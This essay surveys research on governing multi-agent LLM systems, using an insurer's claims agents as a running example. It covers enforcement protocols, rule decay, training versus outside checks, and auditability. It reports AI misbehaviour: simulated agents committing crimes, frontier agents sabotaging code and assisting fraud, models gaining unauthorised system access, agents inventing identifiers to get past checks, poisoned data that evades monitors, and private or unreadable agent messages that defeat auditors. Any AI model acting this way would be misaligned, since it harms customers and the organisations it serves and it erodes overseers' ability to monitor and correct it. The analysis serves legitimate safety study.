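In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report 79 runs of a simulated town. Ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The researchers chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation by another team.

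The experiments used CoordX, a protocol for keeping a shared record of signed actions. Two of the three authors designed the protocol, and all three designed its system of rules, so they had an interest in its success. They registered each study in advance and published the code and every run.

In one study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement and no crimes over five runs in which the software blocked the four criminal actions. In another study, signing the actions without blocking any had no clear effect. A block must also cover every harmful action. When the software allowed a limited amount of intimidation, agents in one run used up the allowance and turned to punching.

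The researchers also tried punishing agents after they committed crimes. When agents could report a crime from anywhere, 92 per cent of reports were proved using the shared record, compared with 42 per cent using witnesses. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses. But agents offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, typically within an hour of game time. Most of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended.

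The condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, helps to explain this. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and the penalty for a proven report was 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. Raising the penalty above about 240 would have made the expected loss larger than the gain, but it might not have stopped the main offender, Anchor. That agent committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the study and had been prompted to "manufacture productive conflict". Its disposition came largely from that instruction, so it is a poor stand-in for an agent trained to obey the law.

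#### When the host cheats

The last study divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the town, checked every action and kept the only log. In the others, every organisation kept the record and checked it independently, and an agent's action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. The researchers then programmed one organisation to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against others.

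| Who checked the actions | Did an organisation cheat? | Crimes in five runs | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | No | 0 | – |
| One host | Yes, the host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | No | 0 | – |
| Every organisation | Yes | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host worked as well as the shared record. Once the host cheated, it upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints against its agents, and all 55 of its false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents. These outcomes follow from the rules of the simulation, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues listed them in advance as checks that the set-up worked. They couldn't predict how the other agents would react. The victims' organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

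The shared record doesn't stop agents from misleading one another with permitted messages, and the study didn't measure this. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol itself. Every other organisation had to accept an action, so the simulated cheat could have rejected legitimate actions, but it never did.

If the insurer and a building firm used such a record for repair payments, the firm could verify that the insurer had approved a payment before it went out. But the firm could also hold up the insurer's other payments by refusing to accept them, so the two companies would need a way to settle disputes. They would also need a bank that pays only when the record allows it.

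## Whether trained-in rules hold better than outside checks

A check in the payment software can stop the assessor from paying without approval, but the insurer might prefer an assessor that never tries to. Supporters of training argue that rules given in a prompt lose influence over long tasks, while trained behaviour is always present. They also argue that a trained model can apply a rule to cases no programmer foresaw. *Think Before You Act* (2026) compares such agents to employees who understand the purpose of a company policy and can follow it in situations the policy doesn't mention.

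### Prompted rules do fade

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents eight formatting rules near the start of a software debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but included a required incident number in every response. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns by itself made almost no difference. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule, so not every model has this weakness.

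Gamage did not test bans on actions, but if they fade in the same way, the insurer's intake agent could put the right claim number on every message and still promise a customer money.

A rule can also disappear from the context. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules on seven models. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in its context, but after one summary the models broke the rules in 30 per cent of runs. In a sample of 81 runs, they never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but broke it 40 per cent of the time when the summary had left it out.

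Violations fell back to zero when the harness reinserted the rule after every summary, which took about 47 tokens. Putting the rule in the system message, which the harness didn't summarise, also worked. But repeating a rule may not always be enough. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can recall a constraint correctly and still fail to follow it.

Fading is therefore a reason not to rely on prompts alone, but it doesn't make training better than outside enforcement, since the payment software checks for an approval however long the conversation is.

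### Trained behaviour in new situations

Chen's results give some support to the claim that trained behaviour is always present. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to break these norms even without a written rule, because developers have trained them to. But the insurer's approval rule is more like the spending limit, and Chen didn't train any company rule into a model.

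Trained-in behaviour may not appear in every setting, even though the weights are always present. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open models on a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user wants to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to realise that it shouldn't delete important files. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. At least four had already had safety training from their developers.

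*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reusable guidance that helped agents with ordinary tasks also made them more likely to take unsafe actions when a request was harmful. Checking each action before it ran reduced violations and kept the benefits of the guidance.

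There is better evidence that a model can learn to follow procedures it hasn't seen before. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and half of the reward depended on how well the model followed a procedure:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

On 39 tasks with patterns that were not in the training data, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent. The model also improved on tasks with unfamiliar tool names. But it never got the right answer on one pattern with deeply nested loops, and with average compliance at 0.80, it still broke many rules.

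These procedures had exact rules and used simple arithmetic tools, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model understands a rule's purpose. *Think Before You Act* reports a closer example, in which an agent recognised that contacting an unverified supplier would create the risk one of its rules was meant to prevent, although the rule didn't mention this case. But the agent worked through its rules in its reasoning, so the example isn't evidence about rules trained into the weights.

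### Five methods on the same roles

*Mind Your Own Role*, by Yang and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of training with other methods. It tests fine-tuning, whose results appeared earlier, against three other ways of preventing agents from overstepping their roles. The first adds one good and one bad example to the prompt. In the second, GPT-4o judges every response and requires a rewrite if the agent has done another role's work. The third, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes while it writes. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent overstepped its role and the average time per ChatDev task.

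| Method | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT, Llama-3.1-8B | Time per ChatDev task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 25.3% | 341 s |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 18.8% | 294 s |
| Judge that orders a rewrite | 15.3% | 15.3% | 461 s |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.5% | 19.3% | 228 s |
| Activation steering | 7.8% | 7.8% | 211 s |

#### How steering works

Steering starts with a direction for each role. The researchers give the model the same task with and without the role instruction and record its activations h at one layer. The average difference is the steering vector:

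v = average of (h with role instruction − h without it)

Next, they train a small classifier on the activations from trajectories in which the agent stayed in its role or overstepped it. While the agent writes, the classifier estimates the probability p that it is overstepping. The software then changes the activations before the model computes the next token:

h′ = h + α · p · v

The constant α sets the overall strength, which was 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the insurer's reviewer is writing an ordinary objection and p is 0.05, the software adds only 0.06 times the vector. If the reviewer starts to work out a new payment itself and p rises to 0.9, the software adds 1.08 times the vector, which pushes the model back towards the reviewer's role.

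Applying the vector at full strength all the time reduced overstepping in ChatDev further, to 5.9 per cent. But it lowered the quality of the software and sometimes produced meaningless text.

Preparing the steering for one role took about a ninth of the computation that fine-tuning did, and 16.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 45.3. The method requires the operator to read and change the model's activations, which an insurer that rents a model over the internet usually can't do.

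#### Why neither training nor judging wins

Fine-tuning did better than the judge in ChatDev and worse in MetaGPT, which was tested with a different model. With about 1,200 tasks per test, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Steering did best in both tests. It may have helped that the classifier used for steering was trained on examples of overstepping as well as good examples, while the adapters were trained only on good ones.

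The judge had an advantage because the same model, GPT-4o, also measured the overstepping, with almost the same instructions. Most of the remaining cases were therefore probably rewrites in which the agent overstepped again. A stricter harness could have rejected those rewrites or ignored any code that a reviewer wrote. The experiment compares training with a check that prompts the agent to rewrite its output, which is weaker than a check that can block an action.

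### What weakens a trained rule

Developers rarely stop training a model after teaching it a rule. The insurer might later train its assessor to write friendlier letters, and this could weaken the approval rule. Plaut tested a similar sequence by training four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness. The measure of how much safety remained was:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

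S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after one followed by the other. If these scores were 2.5, 1.0 and 2.26 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 3, the persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 84 per cent, which is the average Plaut found.

This is encouraging, but the conditions made the safety training more likely to last. The second round of training penalised the model for moving away from its safety-trained version, and both rounds used the same kind of task. Plaut reviews earlier studies of chat models, which found that even harmless later training can make models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

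Outside checks can have the same weakness if they are also trained models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a guard model on harmless data from a specialist field reduced its refusals of harmful requests to zero.

Developers may be able to repair the damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. But the insurer would first have to notice that the rule had weakened.

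It is also unclear how well such repairs last. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, and the best methods reduced the failures significantly. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An insurer that trains its agents on a shared reward would need that test.

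#### When the reward favours breaking the rule

Reinforcement learning can work against a rule when the reward favours breaking it, as with the assessor that skips the review or Cao and colleagues' question-splitting model. Plaut's experiments suggest that this conflict is hard to avoid. Across all the training sequences, models that became safer also became less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77 per cent of the variation. Training for both at once gave a result close to the same line. The models didn't learn to prefer solutions that scored well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, even though the training data contained them.

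#### Bad habits in clean examples

A student model can inherit a teacher's habit from examples that never show it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deleting things. They then had it produce trajectories for safe tasks, such as listing files, and threw out any that contained a word related to deletion. They trained a student on the rest and gave it ambiguous tasks in which it could either delete something or take a milder step.

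The student chose the destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the same model without this training. The size of the effect is uncertain because three training runs gave rates between 8.8 and 59.8 per cent. Some of the effect came from distillation itself rather than the teacher's habit. When the agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect in a simulated system, the effect of distillation itself disappeared, but the inherited habit remained. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of these episodes, compared with 6.4 per cent for the model without this training.

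Suppose the insurer's old assessor tended to reject claims when it could have asked for another photograph. Removing every rejected claim from the training data might not remove the habit, so the insurer would also have to test the new assessor on ambiguous claims and count how often it rejects them.

Screening training data more carefully may not solve the problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude to look for weaknesses in such screening. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed a monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. The monitor was similar to one of several defences that Anthropic uses. Because Claude could practise against it, the result doesn't measure how often this would happen by accident.

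Checking each data set separately can also miss a problem. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour once developers add clean data. Deliberate attacks can defeat trained rules, prompted rules and checks that depend on a model's judgement.

### A low average and the worst case

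Training usually lowers the average rate at which an agent breaks a rule, but a low rate doesn't guarantee that no violation will occur. Suppose the assessor pays without approval in 0.2 per cent of cases and makes 10,000 independent payments. The expected number of violations is

10,000 × 0.002 = 20

The chance of no violations in all 10,000 payments is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. For a 95 per cent chance of no violations, the assessor would have to break the rule no more than once in about 195,000 payments on average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 584,000 test payments with no violations.

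Real violations may not be independent. The assessor might follow the rule perfectly on ordinary claims but always break it when a customer threatens to sue. If customers threaten to sue in 0.2 per cent of claims, tests on a typical mix of claims would show a violation rate of 0.2 per cent. After a storm, such threats might accompany 10 per cent of claims, and the assessor would then make 1,000 unapproved payments in 10,000 claims. More training on ordinary claims wouldn't prevent this.

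In their position paper, Li and colleagues distinguish between making systems "safer in expectation" and making them controllable. Zhang argues that in safety-critical engineering, even a low rate of undetected violations can make a system unfit for use. Rare violations matter more for some rules than for others. The insurer could tolerate 20 letters in the wrong tone more easily than 20 payments to fraudsters.

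An average can also mislead when it includes many tasks that gave an agent little opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, which would put the rate below one per 100 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts came from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the models might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts.

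These incidents also show that outside controls can fail. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

### Using both

Training and outside checks can fail for different reasons, so using both can be safer than using only one. If the assessor attempts 20 unapproved payments and a second model catches 95 per cent of them, one gets through on average. If both models misjudge the same claims, more will get through. An exact check in the payment software would stop all 20, as long as every payment passes through it.

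AI developers already combine trained-in rules with outside checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment in the company's models is unlikely and, separately, that outside measures would probably limit the harm. These measures include monitoring, sandboxes and classifiers that block actions.

A separate guard can enforce a policy better than an agent that polices itself. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a trained guard let through 40 to 44 per cent fewer violations than an agent that had the policy in its own prompt, and it rejected fewer legitimate requests. It still missed about 8 per cent of the violations in the test.

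Enforcement may also reduce attempts to break a rule. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose role limits were only in their prompts with teams whose software enforced them. Both kinds of team completed about the same share of tasks, but verifiers tried to edit code 3.6 times as often when software didn't enforce their limits.

However, blocking forbidden actions doesn't teach an agent how to finish the job properly. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) added checks to two fairly small models doing customer-service tasks. The checks stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. They often invented customer identifiers to get past the required identity check. Hong and colleagues' more capable agents usually coped better with blocked actions, so how much enforcement reduces task completion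 depends partly on the agent.

How well a check works also depends on how it responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven untrained models and found that blocking a wrong tool call with a warning improved compliance in five. The agent could still get the call through by repeating it, so the block was a strong reminder rather than full enforcement. When the software instead ended a run after repeated violations, three of the seven models scored lower than with no intervention, because they had no chance to recover.

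Elkoussy and Perez use the same written rules for run-time checks and for the training reward. This is useful for rules that no check can enforce at the moment of payment, such as "every payment must eventually have a receipt from the customer", because the software can still score the finished run and use that score in training. However, a mistake in the rules would affect both the training and the check. The main experiments didn't put the trained model behind the run-time check, so they don't show how much the combination adds.

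#### Does training make checks cheaper?

A trained agent triggers fewer interventions, but an outside check still has to examine every action. In ChatDev, fine-tuning reduced overstepping responses from 987 to 196. A judge reviewing the fine-tuned agents' responses might therefore order about a fifth as many rewrites, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

Where the outside check is exact and runs in code, training could save a lot of time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* puts the time for one kind of rule check at milliseconds, so most of the time goes to dealing with blocked actions. If training reduces unapproved payments from 5 to 0.2 per cent, the number of blocks per 10,000 payments falls from 500 to 20. At five minutes of staff time per block, that is less than two hours of work instead of about 42.

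The saving is smaller if the check is a model that makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of proper payments. These are the alarms for 10,000 payments:

| | Untrained assessor, 5% violations | Trained assessor, 0.2% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Proper payments flagged | 475 | 499 |
| All alarms | 950 | 518 |
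| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 4% |

Training removes 96 per cent of the violations but only 45 per cent of the alarms, which leaves few real violations among the remaining alarms. Staff might then start clearing alarms without reading them, and the 19 payments that the check had caught could still go out.

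## Whether people can inspect and correct what was trained in

No combination of training and outside checks prevents every mistake, so the insurer must also be able to explain a bad decision and correct its cause. Suppose it refuses the burst-pipe claim because it attributes the damage to a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The customer insists that the pipe burst overnight and complains to a regulator. An auditor has to find out which rule the insurer applied, how it came to apply that rule to the claim, and who approved the refusal.

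### One refusal and two sets of records

The orchestrator that Dennis and colleagues built keeps track of the conversation history and the current node, so the auditor can look up the instruction the model had when it asked about the leak. With a single compiled model, the auditor has much less to look up.

| What the auditor needs | Orchestrator with three agents | Single trained model | Can the conversation log replace it? |
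|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | The template or policy document in use that day | None in the running system, though the flowchart used for training may survive | Only if the agent quoted the rule |
| Branch taken | The stored choice of "slow leak" | No separate record | Often, by inference from the agent's next questions |
| Hand-offs | The intake form and the assessor's proposal | None, because one model did all the work | No |
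| Approval | The reviewer's message and the software's record of it | None, unless outside software requires one | No, since the agent can write that it has approval |
| Version in force | Version numbers of the program, prompts and model | The identity of the weights file, if the insurer logged it | No |

The insurer can keep the approval record under either design if the tool that issues refusals also checks for approval. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes describing each such control with seven items:

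κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the refusal, a is the assessor, x is the act of refusing, r is the customer's claim, and φ is the condition that the reviewer has approved. δ is the software's decision to allow or deny, ε is the signed record, and o is the manager responsible. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a log that nobody can alter records an approval token, the requester's identity and a time for an order above €5,000.

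A conversation log is weaker evidence. In the stolen-car test, the compiled agent wrote "I've confirmed your Premium tier policy" and the orchestrated agent wrote "reviewing account", but neither had an account to look up. Only a record from the policy database would prove that a check happened.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* suggests that the compiled travel model leaves a clearer audit trail, because 64 per cent of its turns contain exactly one question. Asking one question at a time helps an auditor match answers to questions, but it doesn't show which rule the model applied to the answers.

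### Testing a trained procedure path by path

The insurer can partly make up for the missing records by testing the model before using it. A simulated customer could follow a script for each of the insurance flowchart's 2,381 paths without loops, and a program could compare the labelled turns with the flowchart. At an average of 43 seconds per conversation, testing every path once would take about 29 hours, or much less if many conversations ran in parallel. These tests would be far more thorough than the 50 scenarios in the retraining cycle.

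One conversation per path is enough to find the paths that a model always gets wrong, but if the model fails on a path once in 50 conversations, a single test has a 98 per cent chance of missing the fault. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on a path is below 1 per cent, the insurer would need 299 conversations without a failure. Testing every path this way would take about 712,000 conversations.

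Testing each arrow in the flowchart would take fewer conversations than testing every path, because many paths share arrows. But a decision about cover limits what the agent may offer later in the settlement talks, and testing arrows one at a time would miss an offer that breaks that limit.

Loops, such as repeated requests for documents or several rounds of settlement offers, add more cases. A path with two loops that can each repeat up to three times has 16 versions. Without a limit, the number of versions is infinite. A model that handles the second request for documents correctly may still fail at the fifth, when the conversation is much longer. The insurer could limit the number of rounds in code and test up to that limit.

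Testing also leaves a gap because customers write free text and each test uses only one wording. A customer might mention a slow drip and a sudden burst in the same message, and the flowchart may have no arrow for that. The agent's replies can be ambiguous too. In the stolen-car conversation, one reply both confirmed the cover and asked for details of the theft, so a labeller could assign it to either of two stages.

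An orchestrator needs fewer of these tests because its program can only follow transitions defined in the workflow. It can still follow the wrong one, since a language model chooses the branch from the same free text.

### Why a shared reward need not keep messages readable

If the insurer trains several agents together instead of merging them, the auditor can at least look at their messages. But a reward for the right decision doesn't depend on how the agents word those messages. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the same problem in the reasoning of a single model. The expected reward for a task x with the correct answer y is

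R = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z. A private abbreviation that leads to the right answer earns as much as a plain sentence. The same applies if z is the intake agent's message to the assessor.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average KL divergence of a model's output from human language. They prove that fine-tuning on fixed examples puts an upper limit on drift, while rewarding only the final answer does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without losing performance.

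This conclusion goes further than the proof, because the proof's measure of drift includes the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If a model answers wrongly once in 1,000 attempts, the drift is about 0.37. At once in a million, the drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain, even if the model's reasoning remains in plain English.

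Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics. They tested how easy the reasoning was to follow by having three other small models read part of it, without the question, and guess what answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples. Copies of the same model trained in separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning. Qwen showed no such loss. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so the loss may depend on how much new behaviour a model has to learn. The measure is imperfect because it also counts reasoning as harder to follow when it reaches its result late.

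These models worked alone. For evidence about teams, Sullivan and Koller point to older experiments with much simpler agents. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents with a common goal invented their own code from abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues found that words changed meaning when small language models learned to identify objects for each other. Message counts from newer teams, such as Hugging Face's number-sharing agents, don't show whether either of these things is happening.

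#### Rewarding readable messages

Developers can add readability to the reward. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained two agents that run on the same Llama model with

R = R_task − λ₁ · R_tokens + λ₂ / R_loss

The second term penalises long conversations, and on its own it could favour a terse private code. R_loss is low when the original model assigns the text a high probability, so the last term favours ordinary language. On questions where each agent held half the evidence, the best version scored 74.2 on F1, a measure of answer quality, compared with 25.9 for an untrained debate, and used about a tenth as many tokens.

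*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists other possible remedies, including LoRA, freezing some layers and penalising divergence from the original model. Plain language may also help agents work with new partners. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) cites work by Toquebiau and colleagues in which agents that learned to describe their observations in human-defined language adapted to new partners better than agents with invented codes.

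### Ordinary words with a private meaning

A message can be fluent and still mislead an outside reader. Suppose the intake agent and the assessor have come to use "minor damage" for claims above £5,000. Both act on the private meaning, so the team's decisions and reward stay the same, but an auditor reading their messages would think these claims were minor.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this for a pair of jointly trained models. The first describes another model's activations in English, and the second reconstructs the activations from the description. If the first model swaps the meanings of its words consistently and the second reverses the swap, the reconstruction score doesn't change. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader thinks they mean.

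Denamganaï tested for private meanings by giving the writer's descriptions to a reader that had never trained with the writer. For a pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, this outside reader did no worse than the original reader. For a pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better in some tests, which is evidence of private meanings. Training had started from explanations in ordinary English, so the results may differ for agents that learn to communicate mainly from a task reward.

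The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but left out or distorted its details, which made them harder to use than any private meanings did. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect, it scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92 to 100 when it read the conversation itself.

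The insurer could run a similar test by passing the intake agent's messages to a person and to an assessor from another team. If both make worse decisions than the usual assessor, the messages may contain private meanings. The insurer would also have to check that the new readers aren't worse at assessing claims in general.

### Agents that exchange internal states

*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the readable messages between agents. As a language model processes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to write later tokens. In the paper's system, DiffMAS, each agent adds its keys and values to a shared store instead of writing a message. The last agent reads the store and writes an answer in ordinary text. Training compares that answer with the correct one and adjusts a LoRA adapter.

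In the claims office, the auditor would find the refusal letter and large tables of numbers, but no intake form or proposal from the assessor. This is a clearer loss of readability than any drift in wording.

The trained team's headline gain of 26.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, is measured against one untrained agent. A team that exchanged text and trained on the same examples is a more useful baseline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

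| Test | One agent, untrained | Text team, untrained | Text team, trained | Internal states, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 83.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

With the same training data, giving up readable messages did not improve accuracy on AIME 2024, but it raised scores on the other tests by 4.6 to 6.7 points. The gain on AIME 2025 was only two problems. When Yu and colleagues changed the number of communication steps from 10 to 200, accuracy on AIME 2024 varied between 63.3 and 76.7 per cent with no steady trend, so differences of a few problems mean little. An insurer would have to decide whether a gain of this size is worth losing every hand-off record.

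*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, estimates that an internal state can hold about 40,000 bits and a token about 15. It describes a compromise in which agents use internal states among themselves and ordinary language where people need oversight. But an auditor checking a disputed claim needs the exchanges among the agents, which this compromise leaves in internal states. *HyLaT* (2026) combines both kinds of message and found that agents attended to one another's internal states, though it cautions that attention doesn't prove causation.

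Researchers can test whether an unreadable message matters by replacing it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) gave the receiving agent a message about a different problem. In one test on 60 mathematics problems, the correct messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points and messages about other problems raised it by 8.3, so more than half the gain didn't depend on what the message contained about the problem. They tested an existing method without training the agents to communicate, so that share may differ for DiffMAS. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also replaces messages to test their effect, using models that refine a whole text in several passes. If swapping a message changes the assessor's decision, the auditor knows that the message mattered but still can't read what it meant.

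### What can reveal the cause of a decision

Readable records have limits too. The orchestrator's log may contain a language model's choice of "slow leak", but it doesn't establish which part of the conversation led to that choice. A rule in the prompt doesn't prove that the model followed it. Even the model's own explanation may leave out the real cause.

Denamganaï placed hints in multiple-choice questions, then ran the model again without the hints to check whether they had caused its answers. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could detect a hint's influence, but English descriptions of the same activations never mentioned the hint.

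An auditor could use the same method on the refusal. If the insurer has kept the weights and the full conversation, the auditor can remove the customer's remark about an old damp patch and rerun the decision many times. If the share of refusals falls from 90 to 20 per cent, the remark probably mattered. In this respect, a trained model the insurer owns may be easier to investigate than a rented one that its provider has since changed or withdrawn.

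Probes can also detect some role violations. The role probe that Yang and colleagues used for steering sometimes showed the probability of overstepping rise before the agent wrote anything outside its role. An auditor could run a saved conversation through the same weights and look for such a rise.

However, the evidence for these probes covers a narrow range of settings. Yang and colleagues trained them on one set of software tasks and used them on another, but with the same roles, frameworks and models. They report the probes' accuracy only for held-out tasks from the first set. On the second set, they measured how well steering worked, which depends on more than the probes. The probes missed some cases there, which is partly why constant steering prevented more overstepping.

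Each role also needed its own probe, trained on labels from GPT-4o. The experiments didn't test a new role, a model that had been trained further, or agents that had learned to avoid detection. An insurer that retrains its assessor would have to test the probe again, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing.

### Four ways to correct a rule

Suppose the auditor concludes that the insurer may refuse a claim on the grounds that it arose from a slow leak only if a plumber has reported a slow leak. The insurer could try to correct its system in four ways.

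| Correction | How quickly it works | How to verify it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the check in the refusal tool | From the next claim after installation | Test every combination of refusal reason and plumber's report | Agents may try again or give a different reason |
| Change the prompt | From the next conversation | Run many test claims and count refusals without a report | Other behaviour that depends on the prompt |
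| Retrain the model | In under an hour for a small compiled model on fast hardware, plus testing time | Repeat the path tests, including those for unchanged rules | Any step in the procedure |
| Remove an adapter | As soon as the software loads the model without it | Confirm that the original weights are back, then test the workflow | Everything else the adapter taught |

The edited check is the easiest to verify because the same input always produces the same result. The check can confirm that a plumber's report is attached, but it can't reliably judge whether the report supports the refusal. If the assessor starts refusing the same claims for "poor maintenance", the insurer will also have to compare the reasons for refusal before and after the change.

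A new prompt is just as quick to install, but a model's earlier training can keep it from following the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned one policy often failed to follow a changed one. The insurer should therefore test the new instruction on the trained model it uses.

After retraining, the insurer can run the old and new models on the same saved claims, with random variation switched off. Any changed decision unrelated to slow leaks is a possible side effect. If retraining altered 1 per cent of other decisions, a test on 500 independent claims would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The test can't find changes in situations missing from the saved claims.

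Removing an adapter undoes its training, but it doesn't teach the model the new rule about plumbers. Removal also works only if the unwanted behaviour is in a separate adapter and not in the main weights. Complete procedures may have to be trained into the main weights, since Dennis and colleagues found that LoRA learned them much less well than full fine-tuning. In a jointly trained team, the other agents may also have come to rely on what the adapter taught.

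None of these corrections fixes earlier refusals. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that send money or delete messages, since restoring an earlier conversation doesn't undo those actions. Its method traces the record back to where the agent went wrong, lists the changes the agent made and identifies which ones software can reverse. The insurer would have to find every customer it refused because of a supposed slow leak. It can search the stored branches if it used an orchestrator, but if it used a single trained model that recorded no reasons, someone would have to reread the conversations, or have another model do so and check that model's work for mistakes.
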